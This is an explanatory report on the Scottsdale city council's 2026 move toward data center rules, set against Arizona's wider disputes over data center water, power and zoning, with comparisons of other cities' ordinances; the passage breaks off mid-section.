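# Scottsdale's November 2026 move toward data center rules

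## Data centers, zoning and the dispute in Arizona

In November 2026 the city council of Scottsdale, Arizona, directed its city attorney to explore rules for large data centers, the computer complexes behind cloud services and artificial intelligence (AI). Scottsdale had no large data centers, and city staff thought one was unlikely to be built there, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Scottsdale Council Moves to Regulate Data Centers* (2026). Elsewhere in Arizona, Tucson and Chandler had each rejected a large project in 2025, and the state's attorney general wanted to halt all approvals of new ones.

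### What a data center is

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers for storing and processing data, along with their power and cooling equipment. Email, banking and streaming video depend on data centers. The computers run day and night, and nearly all the electricity they use becomes heat, which the operator must remove with moving air, circulating liquid or evaporating water.

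AI has made new data centers much larger. Companies train a large AI model on thousands of specialized chips at once, and it helps to keep the chips close together because they constantly exchange results. Each chip draws far more power than an ordinary server processor, and answering users' requests once the model is trained takes more of the same hardware. Some developers therefore plan campuses. In Glendale, west of Phoenix, one proposal includes three data centers of about 330,000 square feet each and a power plant on the same site, according to ABC15's *Arizona AG calls for statewide pause on new data centers*.

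A data center's size is usually measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. The figure is how much electricity the site can draw at once, not how much it uses over a year. American homes average a little over one kilowatt across the year, so one megawatt drawn around the clock equals the use of very roughly 800 homes, or fewer in Phoenix in July, when air conditioners are running.

Scottsdale has had two small data centers near its airport since around 2000. Kevin Burke, the city's senior director of economic development, said facilities of that kind use 5 to 15 MW, while the smallest "hyperscale" data centers now coming to other communities use 200 MW, The Phoenix Focal reported. By the same rough conversion, a small facility uses as much power as 12,000 homes at most, and a hyperscale one as much as at least 160,000. City staff said the two older buildings operate much like a large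 office or warehouse and have never caused problems. That record is reassuring about small data centers but is weak evidence about one more than ten times the size.

### How an Arizona city controls land use

A city's zoning code divides its land into districts (residential, commercial, industrial and so on) and lists the uses allowed in each. The council's say over a project depends largely on how the code treats the proposed use in that district.

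Some uses are allowed by right, meaning the city must approve any project that meets the written code. Until October 2026, Oro Valley, a town north of Tucson, allowed data centers of any type and size by right in its commercial and tech park zones, with no rules on their energy use, water use or noise. De Leon (2026) reported in *Oro Valley panel backs ban on 'hyperscale' data centers, adds tougher reporting* that town staff told the planning commission the town would legally have to approve any application that met the code. Residents can object to a by-right project, but the council holds no vote at which it could act on their objections.

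A conditional use permit lets a city decide on each project individually. The district allows the use only if the owner applies and officials approve, and they can attach conditions. A 2026 draft by Flagstaff's planning staff would have limited data centers to two heavy industrial zones and required them to get this permit and meet specific development standards, according to a presentation by the City of Flagstaff (2026).

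If the district does not permit the use at all, the owner can ask the council to rezone the property, which changes its district and therefore its permitted uses. A zoning text amendment changes the wording of the code and applies to every property in the districts it names. A city that wants rules in place before anyone applies will usually need a text amendment, since permits and rezonings both begin with an owner's request for a particular site.

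Older zoning codes often did not mention data centers. When Phoenix announced an amendment to its zoning ordinance, the city said the ordinance had not explicitly addressed data centers because they had historically been similar in scope and size to an office or a telecommunication facility. Scottsdale's ordinances still do not define or specifically regulate data centers.

City staff typically draft a text amendment, a planning commission reviews it in public and makes a recommendation, and the elected council votes on it. The council does not have to follow the recommendation. On October 27, 2026, Oro Valley's commission voted 4-1 to recommend banning the largest data centers and ending by-right approval for smaller ones. The next day, the town council set aside the commission's recommended permit route and voted 7-0 to remove all standalone data centers from the town's zoning districts,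 according to De Leon (2026), in *Oro Valley bans standalone data centers, sets aside permit approach for now*.

In Flagstaff, the commission asked staff for a second draft that would prohibit data centers entirely, then recommended it 4-3 with one abstention. Staff had prepared that draft on a shortened schedule because the city had already announced a hearing, and they then asked the council to close the hearing so they could study the subject more fully. Scottsdale had no such deadline when it began its own inquiry.

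### Scottsdale's government

Scottsdale borders Phoenix on the northeast and had about 241,000 residents at the 2020 census. It has a council-manager government: an elected council sets policy and passes ordinances, and a professional city manager runs the departments. The council has seven members, including Mayor Lisa Borowsky, according to the City of Scottsdale's *Scottsdale City Council Special Meeting Minutes* (2025), which also list the city manager, treasurer, clerk and an interim city attorney as present.

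The city attorney is the council's legal adviser. The agenda for that same November 2025 meeting included a request for an executive session, which is closed to the public, to consult the city's attorneys. Planning staff handle the zoning code. *Scottsdale City Council Regular Meeting and Work Study Session* (City of Scottsdale, 2025) lists the senior director of planning and development services as the staff contact for a September 2025 text amendment on accessory dwelling units (small second homes on a residential lot), and shows that the council had an ordinance to adopt. The data center direction of November 2026 came at a much earlier stage, when the council asked a lawyer to look into possible rules and did not change the code.

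### How data centers became a public issue in Arizona

Arizona had 98 data centers operating and 86 planned or under construction in spring 2026, according to Pew Research Center figures reported by Axios Phoenix (2026). Phoenix is the fourth-largest major U.S. market by operating capacity. Developers there have requested so much electricity that data centers could account for about two-thirds of the area's power demand if every project were built, according to Phoenix Mayor Kate Gallego. Harder (2026) notes in *Phoenix mayor walks fine line on AI boom* that many of these projects may never go ahead. Utilities still have to plan for unusually large growth. Kevin Thompson, a member of the Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, said in Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch* (2026) that they must double within four to five years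 what took them more than a century to build.

The first well-known refusal came in Tucson. Project Blue was a plan for a hyperscale complex on land outside the city limits, and its developers wanted the city to annex the site. The council turned the project down in August 2025. On August 6 it also moved to speed up an ordinance on large water users and to begin amending the zoning code for large data centers, according to the City of Tucson's *Motions Adopted Under Aug. 6, 2025, Study Session Item 8/Project Blue* (2025). The trade publication AZBEX described the rules that followed a year later as exceptionally strict.

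Project Blue continued after Tucson's refusal. On December 10, 2025, the Corporation Commission approved a private agreement under which Tucson Electric Power would supply the complex. Attorney General Kris Mayes contested the decision, objecting that the developers could set electricity rates in secret, outside the public process (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Kris Mayes Contests Utility Regulators Hasty Approval*). By August 2026, Tucson residents were complaining that the project's contractors had taken city water to the construction site without permission, AZ Luminaria (2026) reported. A city can withhold annexation and its own approvals, but developers may still find land and power outside its limits.

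Chandler, a suburb southeast of Phoenix, had more control over its case because the site was inside the city and the developer needed it rezoned. The New York firm Active Infrastructure wanted to build an AI data center on the Price Road corridor. Former U.S. Senator Kyrsten Sinema, co-chair of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, spoke for the project at the planning commission in October 2025. She argued that Chandler could still decide how and when such data centers arrived, but would lose that choice once federal law overrode local rules. The commission voted 5-1 to recommend approval. Fox Business' *Arizona city unanimously rejects AI data center after residents' outcry* (2025) reported that the city council unanimously rejected the project on December 11, to cheers from the audience.

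Objections to the data center concerned jobs as well as water and power. When Chandler's mayor, Kevin Hartke, asked how many people the data center alone would employ, the developer's chief executive answered 50 to 80, according to Phoenix New Times. Chandler's voter-approved general plan reserves the Price Road corridor for high-value companies that create more jobs than that. The council therefore had a planning reason to refuse that did not depend on forecasts about water or the electric grid.

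Other councils were more receptive to data centers. Deseret News (2026) reported that in January 2026 the town council of Marana, near Tucson, unanimously approved rezoning two 300-acre parcels for a data center, and that opponents prepared a referendum. In Glendale, council member Lauren Tolmachoff told an August workshop that the three-building project there would be built whether or not the city annexed the land, because the developer already held development rights from the county.

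In late August 2026 Attorney General Mayes proposed that Arizona halt approvals and construction of new data centers, especially hyperscale ones for AI, until the state had a plan to manage the industry's growth. The reasons were mostly water and power. The federal government had cut Arizona's Colorado River supply by almost 30 percent, and two of the state's utilities were seeking double-digit rate increases, which Mayes attributed partly to the cost of serving data centers. *Attorney General Mayes Calls for Statewide Pause on Data Centers*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, also cites a 2025 estimate that water demand related to data centers could rise by more than 450 percent in greater Phoenix, and an Arizona State University study that found data centers can warm their surroundings by as much as four degrees Fahrenheit. The water estimate assumes that developers complete every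 planned project, so it is better read as an upper bound than as a forecast.

Mayes cannot impose a pause herself. The legislature would have to pass one, and Governor Katie Hobbs, a fellow Democrat, has rejected the idea and said the state needs the "right balance" (Colman 2026, *'We don't need 50 more data centers.'*). Gallego also opposes a blanket moratorium and prefers local control over where data centers go. Democrats won both legislative chambers and Hobbs won re-election in November, so the disagreement is now within the governing party. On December 3 Mayes told a town hall in Cochise County, where SpaceX wants to build a data center called Colossus 3, that the attorney general's office would help draft a moratorium bill for the session opening in January (De Leon 2026, *At Cochise town hall, Mayes says she'll help write a bill*). She also told a supporter of the SpaceX project that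 she was not flatly opposed to data centers.

### The industry's reply

The industry and its supporters say much of the opposition comes from poor information. In a guest commentary for the Arizona Capitol Times, Walker (2026) accepted that residents have genuine concerns about water, electricity costs and quality of life, but argued that misinformation had taken the place of trustworthy facts. Walker called data centers one of the most misunderstood industries in the country. Dan Diorio, vice president of state policy at the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Axios that AI and other new technologies have created a vast and growing demand for digital infrastructure, and that data centers bring significant tax revenue. Diorio sees public meetings as a way for developers to explain the benefits and dispel fears about water use.

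Supporters also took their case to the public with a billboard campaign in Arizona in September 2026, which responded to some of the criticism of data centers (Klepp, 2026, *New Arizona billboards defend data centers*). Two months earlier, *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (Baumhardt, 2026) had traced advertising in seven states to the Data Center Coalition, which had registered new nonprofits with names such as Oregon Connects and Pennsylvania Connects. National opposition was growing. In a July poll that Colman cites, 41 percent of respondents said they would oppose a data center within three miles of their home, up from 28 percent in January.

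Even some opponents accept that data centers bring in revenue. Lupe Conchas, a Glendale councilman who opposes the project there, acknowledged that it would have a "big fiscal impact" of $14.4 million. Meanwhile, the state has become less willing to subsidize data center growth. In the summer of 2026, it paused new applications for its data center sales tax exemption for three years.

The case for outreach is harder to judge. The Glendale developers had held open houses, hearings and public meetings, and Diorio said that such outreach should be the norm. April Butler, who lives near the site, told ABC15 that residents "were basically told this is going to be built."

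## What the Scottsdale council did between July and November 2026

Mayor Lisa Borowsky first asked the council to consider data center rules on July 1, 2026, nearly five months before news outlets reported the direction to the city attorney. She made two motions that evening, and Councilwoman Solange Whitehead seconded both. Item 23 concerned large water users in Scottsdale, and item 24 concerned data centers and the zoning code. The council spent about nine minutes on the two items, mostly on finding a date, according to the City of Scottsdale's *July 1, 2026 Regular Meeting and Work Study Session Closed Caption Transcript* (2026).

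### The July motion on large water users

Borowsky told the council that she had thought of the subject about a month earlier, at a mayors' conference in Long Beach, California. She also had in mind Axon, the company that makes Taser stun guns. Council members had talked a good deal about whether water would be a problem with Axon, and the city attorney had advised Borowsky that Scottsdale could not require the company to bring its own water and could be sued for trying.

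A large water user ordinance would instead put the same duties on every customer above a set level of use. Borowsky said Phoenix and plenty of other municipalities already had one. She said Scottsdale might consider requiring large users to write a conservation plan, or to find and buy their own water. It might also require data centers to install what she called a "circulatory system" for their water.

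Her motion was broader than those examples. It was a request for the city's charter officers, the senior officials who answer directly to the council, to bring opinions and recommendations on large water users to a future meeting. Voting for it meant agreeing to hold a discussion, and imposed no conservation plan or other duty on anyone.

The threshold for a "large" user is also unsettled. Borowsky first put it at 250,000 acre-feet, then corrected herself to 250,000 gallons per year. Neither figure makes sense. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, so the first figure equals more than 900 gallons a day for every Scottsdale resident. The second is about 685 gallons a day, roughly what two American households use, and would include many ordinary restaurants. She may well have meant 250,000 gallons a day. The city has not checked the captions for accuracy, so the number is best left out of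 any description of what Scottsdale is considering.

Nobody argued against the idea, but members disagreed about when to discuss it. Councilwoman Jan Dubauskas supported the motion and wanted to discuss data centers at a water workshop the council had already planned. Borowsky agreed to combine the two discussions if the timing worked, but wanted to discuss data centers in August "without further delay."

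Councilman Adam Kwasman also supported an August meeting, but he did not want the council to meet just before a pending federal ruling and then have to meet again. He did not name the ruling. Given the subject, it was probably the federal decision on Colorado River supplies.

City Manager Greg Caton preferred September, saying that the first meetings after the summer break tend to have long agendas and that by September the council would have the federal information Kwasman wanted. Councilman Barry Graham then proposed "August or September" to give staff some flexibility, and said he would support the motion on those terms. Borowsky accepted the change and called the vote.

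She returned to the subject at the end of the meeting, after the city's lobbyist, Marc Osborn of the law firm Kutak Rock, had briefed the council on the state legislature. She told Osborn that the large water user idea would probably need to involve the state at some point, depending on "how extreme we go." The legislature can narrow the powers that any Scottsdale data center rule will depend on, and Osborn had just described a session in which cities fought off very aggressive attempts to take away their control over zoning and design standards. He thought legislators were losing interest in such changes, but called it "still a battle."

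### The July motion on data center zoning

Item 24 went faster. Borowsky asked for a zoning ordinance with more specific requirements for data centers, including "significant noise abatement" and water conservation. She described an enclosed system in which a data center brings its own water and recycles it to cool the equipment. She said she had forgotten the term for this, but the recycling part matches closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same liquid instead of constantly drawing new water.

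Her description combines two requirements that a council could impose separately: closed-loop cooling and a data center bringing its own water. A data center could fill a closed-loop system from the city's pipes. It could also buy its own water and, with a different cooling system, lose most of it to evaporation.

Borowsky thought a data center proposal was possible and wanted rules "on the books as soon as possible" so that the council would not be writing them while an application was coming forward. A council that waits for an application has to debate general rules while one company's project is pending, and the applicant may argue that the rules are aimed at that project. Arizona's property-rights law gives a city more reasons to care about timing.

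Borowsky also doubted that data centers needed a work study session, an informal meeting where Scottsdale council members talk through a subject with staff and give direction. She preferred a regular agenda item that allowed both discussion and action, which she thought would be quicker, but she left the choice to staff. Whitehead seconded the motion, no other member commented, and Borowsky called the vote. No member of the public spoke on either item.

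Borowsky called both votes, but the transcript gives no result or count for either. Item 23 almost certainly passed, because five of the seven members (Borowsky, Whitehead, Dubauskas, Kwasman and Graham) had spoken in favor of it before the vote. The evidence that item 24 passed is weaker, since only the mover and the seconder spoke. But when Borowsky's next motion, on salary discussions for charter officers, got no second, she announced that it had died, and she made no such announcement after item 24.

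### August to October

Neither subject was on the agenda at the council's next four regular meetings. The first was the following evening, July 2. The marked copy of the Scottsdale City Council's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026) shows that the council approved six routine items, heard a report on a museum's marketing and adjourned in under an hour. Nobody had expected data centers to come up that soon. The members then took their summer break.

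Caton's forecast about August was right. The Scottsdale City Council's published agenda for August 24 had 32 items, including 26 on the consent agenda, which the council can pass in a single vote. Two of the others were requests from Whitehead for future discussions, one on public comment and one on political signs.

On August 25, Borowsky asked for a work study session on expanding the city's water conservation incentives. Her request covered hot water circulators, turf removal, rainwater harvesting and smart irrigation controllers, and proposed seeking rebate money from the Salt River Project and the Central Arizona Project, two of the region's big water suppliers. This did not carry out the July motion, because such incentives pay customers, mostly homeowners, to use less water, while a large water user ordinance would impose duties on the biggest customers. A single work study could still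 have covered both.

According to the August 25 agenda, when a member asks for a future item, the Scottsdale City Council may tell the city manager or another charter officer to put the subject on a later agenda, tell that officer to investigate and answer the council in writing, or take no action. It cannot pass an ordinance at that stage. Borowsky's July motions were for the first option, so even a unanimous vote would only have put the subject on a later agenda.

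The Scottsdale City Council's next chance to take up the rules was on September 8. The agenda that evening had 14 numbered items and the minutes of the July 1 meeting to approve, but no data center ordinance, large water user ordinance or water work study. By then the federal government had made its cut to Arizona's Colorado River supply. If that was the ruling Kwasman had wanted to wait for, there was no longer a reason to wait.

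The next regular meeting was due on September 22. It is unclear whether the water work study took place then or in October, or whether either July request came back before November.

### The November direction

ABC15 first reported on November 26 that the council had directed its attorney to explore regulating large-scale data centers (Ryman, 2026, *Scottsdale eyes data center rules even as big projects stay away*). The most detailed account of the discussion is an unsigned staff article that The Phoenix Focal published a day later. It places the discussion at "a recent council meeting" and does not give the date, the vote count or the name of the member who made the motion. The quotations below all come from that article, which is a weaker source than the July transcript.

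Whitehead wanted to act because of "the noise, the water usage and the energy demands." Borowsky wanted the city attorney to look at "what is appropriate and is relied upon by other communities" to protect residents. She again argued that Scottsdale should be ready before an application arrived.

Kwasman objected that data centers were not an issue in Scottsdale and called the discussion grandstanding, but then supported the motion. In July he had questioned only the date of the water discussion and said nothing about item 24. His November vote is weak evidence that he wants new rules, because a member can think a problem unlikely and still see little harm in asking a lawyer to study it.

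Resident Malcolm Sebal told a reporter that neighbors were uneasy about who might lease the site of an elementary school due to close at the end of the school year. "We don't want an AI data center sitting here," Sebal said. The article does not mention any plan to put one there.

The July motions and the November direction are likely connected, though no document confirms it. Both times, Borowsky and Whitehead pressed the subject and Borowsky gave the same reason for acting early. The November discussion may have been a delayed return of item 24 or a new request.

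### What members named as options

In July, Borowsky described specific duties a rule might impose. The members quoted in November mainly described problems and left the attorney to find solutions.

| Subject | July 1 | November |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Borowsky: conservation plans; large users finding and buying their own water; cooling that recirculates water | Whitehead: water use, as a concern |
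| Noise | Borowsky: significant noise abatement at data centers | Whitehead: noise, as a concern |
| Electricity | Not raised | Whitehead: energy demand, as a concern |
| Other cities' rules | Borowsky: Phoenix's large water user ordinance, as an example | Borowsky: safeguards that other communities rely on |

The council did not vote on a list of options at either meeting. Electricity was the only new subject in November, and Whitehead named it without proposing a rule. No member raised a ban, a size limit, a conditional use permit or a restriction to industrial districts in July, and none is quoted as raising one in November. Other Arizona cities are using or debating these tools, and Borowsky's request to look at other communities could lead the attorney to any of them. Still, the council members' statements are not enough to report that Scottsdale is considering a ban, for example.

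### What the direction did and did not do

The council asked its city attorney to explore possible regulations. It did not adopt a rule, set a date to discuss one, or pause applications. The same zoning code, which does not define data centers, would apply to an application filed in June 2026 and one filed in December.

The scope of the research is also loosely defined. Both news accounts describe the subject as "large-scale" data centers, a limit Borowsky had not put on item 24 in July, but neither gives a number for "large-scale". The research could therefore include or exclude any facility between the size of Scottsdale's two small ones and a hyperscale campus.

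The November direction was in some ways more limited than the July motions. Borowsky's motions were meant to bring recommendations to a public meeting in August or September, and she hoped the council could act on data center zoning at that meeting. The November direction gave one official a research task with no deadline. It most resembles the second of the council's three standard responses, in which an officer investigates and reports back in writing.

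Giving the task to a lawyer may also reduce how much of the discussion the public sees. The council's agendas carry a standing notice that a majority may vote to go into closed session for legal advice on any listed item. Members could hear the attorney's first conclusions there, including any view of which rules would expose the city to lawsuits, but they would have to vote on an ordinance in a public meeting.

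A zoning change would also have to go through the planning commission first. Tucson's rules took about a year after its council told staff to begin amending the code. At that pace, Scottsdale would have an ordinance in late 2027, but it could take longer because its council has so far asked only for legal research.

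## Could a large data center be built in Scottsdale?

City staff think a large data center is unlikely in Scottsdale, mainly because land is limited. Kevin Burke, the senior director of economic development, told the council that "we simply don't have the site availability" of other communities in the region, according to The Phoenix Focal. But a council member says a developer has already raised the idea with her, and the city's zoning code appears to allow data centers on industrial land without a council vote.

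### The shortage of large sites

Recent data center proposals in Arizona have needed a lot of land. In October 2026, Glendale's council voted to annex 160 acres for two data center projects (Christiansen, 2026, *Glendale approves 160-acre data center annexation amid neighbor concerns*). Project Gravel, an eight-building proposal near Sahuarita, south of Tucson, would also cover 160 acres (Cree, 2026, *New 160-acre data center proposed in Sahuarita*). Marana rezoned more than 600 acres in January (AZBEX, *Opposition Group Drops Plans for Data Center Referendum*), and SpaceX wants nearly 750 acres in Cochise County (The Phoenix Focal, 2026, *SpaceX's $50 Billion Data Center Plan for Cochise County Draws Community Pushback*).

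Scottsdale has little comparable land, and other industries want its large tracts. *Prime Site at Loop 101 & Hayden Rd Intersection*, a flyer from the broker De Rito Partners, describes a 77-acre tract beside the freeway in north Scottsdale. Banner Health bought 48 acres of it, and ASM, which makes equipment for chip factories, bought 21. About eight acres were still for sale, one-twentieth of what Glendale annexed. This is only one tract, but it fits what Burke told the council.

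Developers also reuse sites that have already been built on. In Casa Grande, between Phoenix and Tucson, a company called AZ Sourcing wants to turn the derelict PhoenixMart into a tech park (Hadley, 2026, *Abandoned site in Casa Grande could be turned into a data center*). Scottsdale has aging commercial property too. A law firm seeking a zoning change there in 2024 wrote that office vacancies persisted across the city and that demand would stay low indefinitely. That claim served its client's interest, but a count of empty parcels would still miss sites that an owner could clear and rebuild.

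Expensive land would not necessarily keep data centers out either. EdgeCore, a Denver data center developer, paid nearly $44 million for about 44 acres in Mesa, or roughly $1 million an acre, according to Malone Méndez in *Mesa planners approve downsized data center complex*.

Burke also compared the airport data centers, at 5 to 15 MW, only with hyperscale projects of at least 200 MW. A shortage of very large sites makes a 200 MW campus unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence against a project of 40 or 80 MW, which would need less land and still be far larger than any data center in the city.

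### Kwasman's objection

Councilman Adam Kwasman was more dismissive than Burke. In November he called the council's discussion "just grandstanding."

There is a reasonable argument that council members could win credit with residents for stopping something that was never going to be built. Nobody had applied to build a large data center in Scottsdale, and the city official responsible for attracting business thought a hyperscale one was unlikely. According to staff, the city's two small data centers had run for about 25 years without causing problems. Data centers had also become unpopular across the state.

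New rules also take up city attorneys' and planners' time, and landowners may seek compensation. TMR Investors sued Marana for $350 million, alleging that the town's data center regulations had reduced the value of the company's property (Cree, 2026, *Marana council delays vote on data center zoning exception*). Someone could therefore sensibly prefer to wait for a real proposal before adopting rules.

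Waiting for a proposal is safe only if the council would get to vote on it, and it probably would not for some land in Scottsdale. Kwasman also called data centers "not an issue" about twelve weeks after a news outlet reported that a developer was interested.

### Baker Development's approach to a council member

*Developer May Be Eyeing Data Center in Scottsdale* (Graber, 2026), published on September 3, 2026, reports that Councilwoman Solange Whitehead said someone from Baker Development, a Scottsdale-based real estate company, had approached her at an event about possibly building a data center in the city. She said she shut the conversation down before they discussed any details.

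Warren Baker, the company's chief executive, had donated $1,000 to Whitehead's re-election campaign, and Daniel Slack, its president and chief operating officer, had donated $2,500. Whitehead returned both checks. She told Graber that keeping the money would look like a conflict of interest and that she would evaluate the project fairly.

Her account is not entirely consistent, because she also said the company had "a big data center proposed for Scottsdale," which sounds much firmer than a conversation that ended before any details came up. No one had filed a formal application with the city, and neither Baker nor Slack answered repeated requests for comment. The evidence for a project therefore comes from one person, who had already seconded the mayor's July motion for data center rules. Still, politicians do not usually return $3,500 over a casual conversation, and she named the company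 publicly.

Baker has also developed land for a data center before, as part of its redevelopment of a 72-acre Phoenix site where Motorola once made semiconductors. The company planned up to 2 million square feet there for data centers or manufacturing, among other uses, according to Construction Reporter's *Plans Moving Forward in Phoenix for Redevelopment of Former Motorola Manufacturing Site*. It has since delivered one of the site's four parcels to a data center user, and Slack has promoted the property's "substation-level power" to other companies, according to Spiess's *Baker Completes First Phase at 72-Acre Redevelopment of Former Motorola Manufacturing Facility*.

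Nobody has said publicly where in Scottsdale Baker might build. Baker's website lists the 47-acre General Dynamics site on East McDowell Road, which has industrial zoning, but describes it as suitable for headquarters, manufacturing, logistics or warehouses. County records showed that General Dynamics still owned the land. Graber did not report any proposal for a data center there.

The listing does not rule out a data center either. The same website describes a 72-acre Baker property in central Phoenix as an office development, but that property is probably the former Motorola site, where a data center user already has a parcel.

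Whitehead and Burke could both be right, because Burke was talking about hyperscale campuses of 200 MW or more and Whitehead gave no size. A 50 MW project would be big for Scottsdale but much smaller than those campuses.

### How much power 47 acres could support

The General Dynamics site is a realistic example of a large site in Scottsdale because it is close in size to the 48 acres that Banner Health bought in the north of the city. No one has proposed a data center there, but three Arizona projects give a rough idea of what a site that size could hold.

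The first is EdgeCore's planned 720 MW campus on 750 acres in Florence, southeast of Phoenix. Those figures come from *The Dobson Land Deal*, a campaign page opposing a candidate for president of the Salt River Project utility. The second is EdgeCore's project in Mesa, where the planning board approved two buildings of 618,480 square feet each on roughly 90 acres. The third is Baker's own site in Phoenix.

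| Project | Site | Planned size | Size per acre | Same density on 47 acres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeCore, Florence | 750 acres | 720 MW | 0.96 MW | 45 MW |
| EdgeCore, Mesa | About 90 acres | 1.24 million sq ft | 13,700 sq ft | 650,000 sq ft |
| Baker, Phoenix | 72 acres | Up to 2 million sq ft | 27,800 sq ft | 1.3 million sq ft |

The Mesa and Phoenix results are in floor space, so converting them to megawatts requires assuming how much power each square foot uses. At 150 watts per square foot of building, a rough figure that comes from neither developer, 47 acres would hold about 97 MW at the Mesa density and 196 MW at the Phoenix density. Buildings full of AI chips can use twice as much power per square foot, which would bring even the Mesa layout close to 200 MW.

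The Florence density, which gives the low result, probably understates what a city site could hold, because developers with hundreds of acres of rural land have little reason to pack buildings tightly. The Phoenix density, which gives the high result, is closer to a maximum, because 2 million square feet was the upper limit for the whole site and some of that space could go to manufacturing.

All three estimates also assume that the whole site is usable, that a utility can deliver the power, and that Scottsdale's limits on height and building size allow the same density. Height could matter a great deal. EdgeCore's Mesa buildings have several stories. In 2021 Baker bought 28.4 acres of the former Motorola land, according to Real Estate Daily News' *CBRE Announces Sale of 28.4-Acre Industrial Redevelopment Site in Phoenix* (2021). Baker planned to build either 800,000 square feet of data center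 space there or an industrial project half that size, according to Rose Law Group Reporter's *Baker buys site in Phoenix* (2021). A strict height limit could remove much of the difference in size between the two options.

A large data center may also need room for a substation, which lowers high-voltage electricity to a voltage the site can use. EdgeCore's original Mesa plan included a 350,000-square-foot substation, which is about eight acres, or a sixth of a 47-acre site.

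A 200 MW data center would therefore be hard to fit on 47 acres, though tall buildings or very dense equipment might make it possible. A smaller one would fit easily. Even at the Florence density, the site could hold a data center with a power demand three times the upper figure Burke gave for Scottsdale's existing ones.

### What the current code would do with an application

Scottsdale has no ordinance specific to data centers, but its other rules would apply to one. *Data Center Handout* (2026), a comparison of local rules by the Phoenix suburb of Goodyear, groups Scottsdale with Glendale and Peoria as cities that generally rely on their existing industrial and commercial standards.

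The main rule is that owners may use a building only for the uses that the City of Scottsdale's *Land Use Tables* allow in the building's zoning district. A "P" in the tables means the use is permitted by right. A "CU" means it needs a conditional use permit, which the council may be able to revoke later.

One row of the table covers "data processing, hosting and related service." The wording closely matches a federal industry category that includes web hosting and computer data processing, so a data center fits naturally in this row. The law firm that wrote about office vacancies included a copy of the table in its application, Bergin, Frakes, Smalley & Oberholtzer's *Proposed Text Amendment to Scottsdale Zoning Ordinance Table 11.201A* (2024). In that copy, the row has a "P" for the city's two industrial districts, I-1 (Industrial Park) and I-G (Light Employment), nothing for any other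 district in the table, and no requirement for a conditional use permit.

The row also sets no limit on size, power, water or noise. The code is stricter about some other uses. A place of worship can be no more than 30 feet tall, apart from steeples and similar features. A big-box store within 1,300 feet of homes generally needs a conditional use permit. The city set special limits on uses it expected to bother neighbors, and it apparently did not expect data processing to do so.

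The law firm's copy of the table dates from October 2023, and the council has since passed three ordinances amending that section. The numbered limits they appear to have added concern apartment conversions, accessory dwelling units and accessory buildings, so the data processing row has probably stayed the same. Anyone relying on it should still check the current table with the city.

Under the City of Scottsdale's *Administration and Procedures*, the zoning administrator, not the council, would first decide whether a modern data center belongs in that row. The administrator is the city manager or an employee the manager chooses. Anyone can request an official interpretation in writing, and the administrator responds within 45 days. An aggrieved person then has 30 days to appeal to the Board of Adjustment, and an appeal may put the matter on hold, according to the City of Scottsdale's *Zoning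 Ordinance Interpretations*.

A developer would have the easier argument on industrial land, because the table names data hosting and a large data center hosts data. Opponents could reply that the drafters had in mind something like the two buildings near the airport, and that a project drawing ten times the power is a different use. The code offers little support for that reply. Zoneomics' *Definitions*, a copy of the zoning code's glossary, has no entry for "data center" or "data processing," so no official definition limits the category.

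If the administrator agreed with the opponents, the developer could try to have the project treated as an "analogous use." The code defines this as a use that resembles the permitted ones and is no more "deleterious, obnoxious or harmful" than they are. The project's size would then count against the developer, because the decision would depend largely on noise and other effects on neighbors.

The owner of an empty office building might make the same argument, but it is weak, because the table gives data processing its own row and leaves it out of the office district, and the code treats the uses it names as generally separate. In support, the owner could point out that offices are allowed by right in most commercial districts and that city staff compared the airport data centers to a large office or warehouse.

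An on-site power plant, like the one in the Glendale proposal, would be harder to approve. The land use table does not list private power plants. A developer could call the plant an accessory use, but the code requires such uses to be customary and "clearly subordinate" to the main use. Backup generators would probably qualify, but a plant that supplies an entire campus might not. In that case, the administrator could require some other approval.

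A more conventional data center on I-1 or I-G land would most likely be approved by right. The council would not vote on whether it belonged there, but the developer would still need building permits and design approval, and would have to follow any conditions attached to the property in earlier zoning cases. Oro Valley's staff also expected no hyperscale application when the town's planning commission took up the subject in October, De Leon reported.

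Mayor Lisa Borowsky argues for having rules ready before an application arrives. Her answer to Kwasman is strongest for industrial land, where the council would have few ways to stop a project that met the existing code.

The council has much more control outside the industrial districts, where a developer would generally have to ask for a rezoning or a change to the table. Private applicants sometimes ask for changes to the table. The law firm's 2024 application, for example, asked the city to allow indoor storage in the office district with a conditional use permit. The council can refuse either kind of request.

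That should be some reassurance to Malcolm Sebal, the resident who worried that an AI data center might replace a closing elementary school. Neighborhood schools usually stand on residential land. If this one does, a data center company that leased it from the school district would still need the council to approve a zoning change before operating there. The council would have to consider the change in public, and Sebal's neighbors could object.

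## Zoning options: definitions, size limits, permits and bans

The zoning rules below come from other Arizona cities. Scottsdale's city attorney could use them as models, but the city council has not endorsed any of them.

Three of the five adopted rules in the table use a planned area development (PAD), a zoning district that a council approves for one site, with its own uses and standards. Tucson also accepts a planned community development (PCD), a similar district.

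| City | Adopted | Data centers covered | Where they can go | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandler | December 8, 2022 | All except small ones serving the site's owner | PADs that explicitly include them | Council rezoning |
| Phoenix | July 2, 2025 | All except small ones serving the site's owner | Five commercial and industrial districts | Special permit from the council |
| Mesa | July 8, 2025 | Those that are a site's principal use | General or heavy industrial land with a PAD | Council rezoning |
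| Tucson | August 5, 2026 | Over 25,000 square feet or 20 MW | PAD or PCD | Council rezoning |
| Oro Valley | October 28, 2026 | All standalone data centers | Nowhere | None available |

### Defining a data center

Chandler's rule is the oldest of the five. The city's *Ordinance No. 5033* covers a facility, or part of one, that houses networked computers and telecommunications equipment for the remote storage, processing and distribution of data. The word "remote" suggests computers that serve people somewhere else, so an office's own servers arguably fall outside the definition.

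Mesa defines a data center by a building's principal use. The city's *Ordinance No. 5957* also lists activities that count, including AI, cryptocurrency mining, weather modeling and genome sequencing. That list would make it hard for the owner of a cryptocurrency mine to argue that the building isn't a data center.

In March 2023, Mesa's zoning administrator classified data centers as "indoor warehousing and storage," which allowed them wherever the code allowed that kind of warehouse. The city's 2025 ordinance ended that interpretation and rewrote the warehouse definition to exclude data centers.

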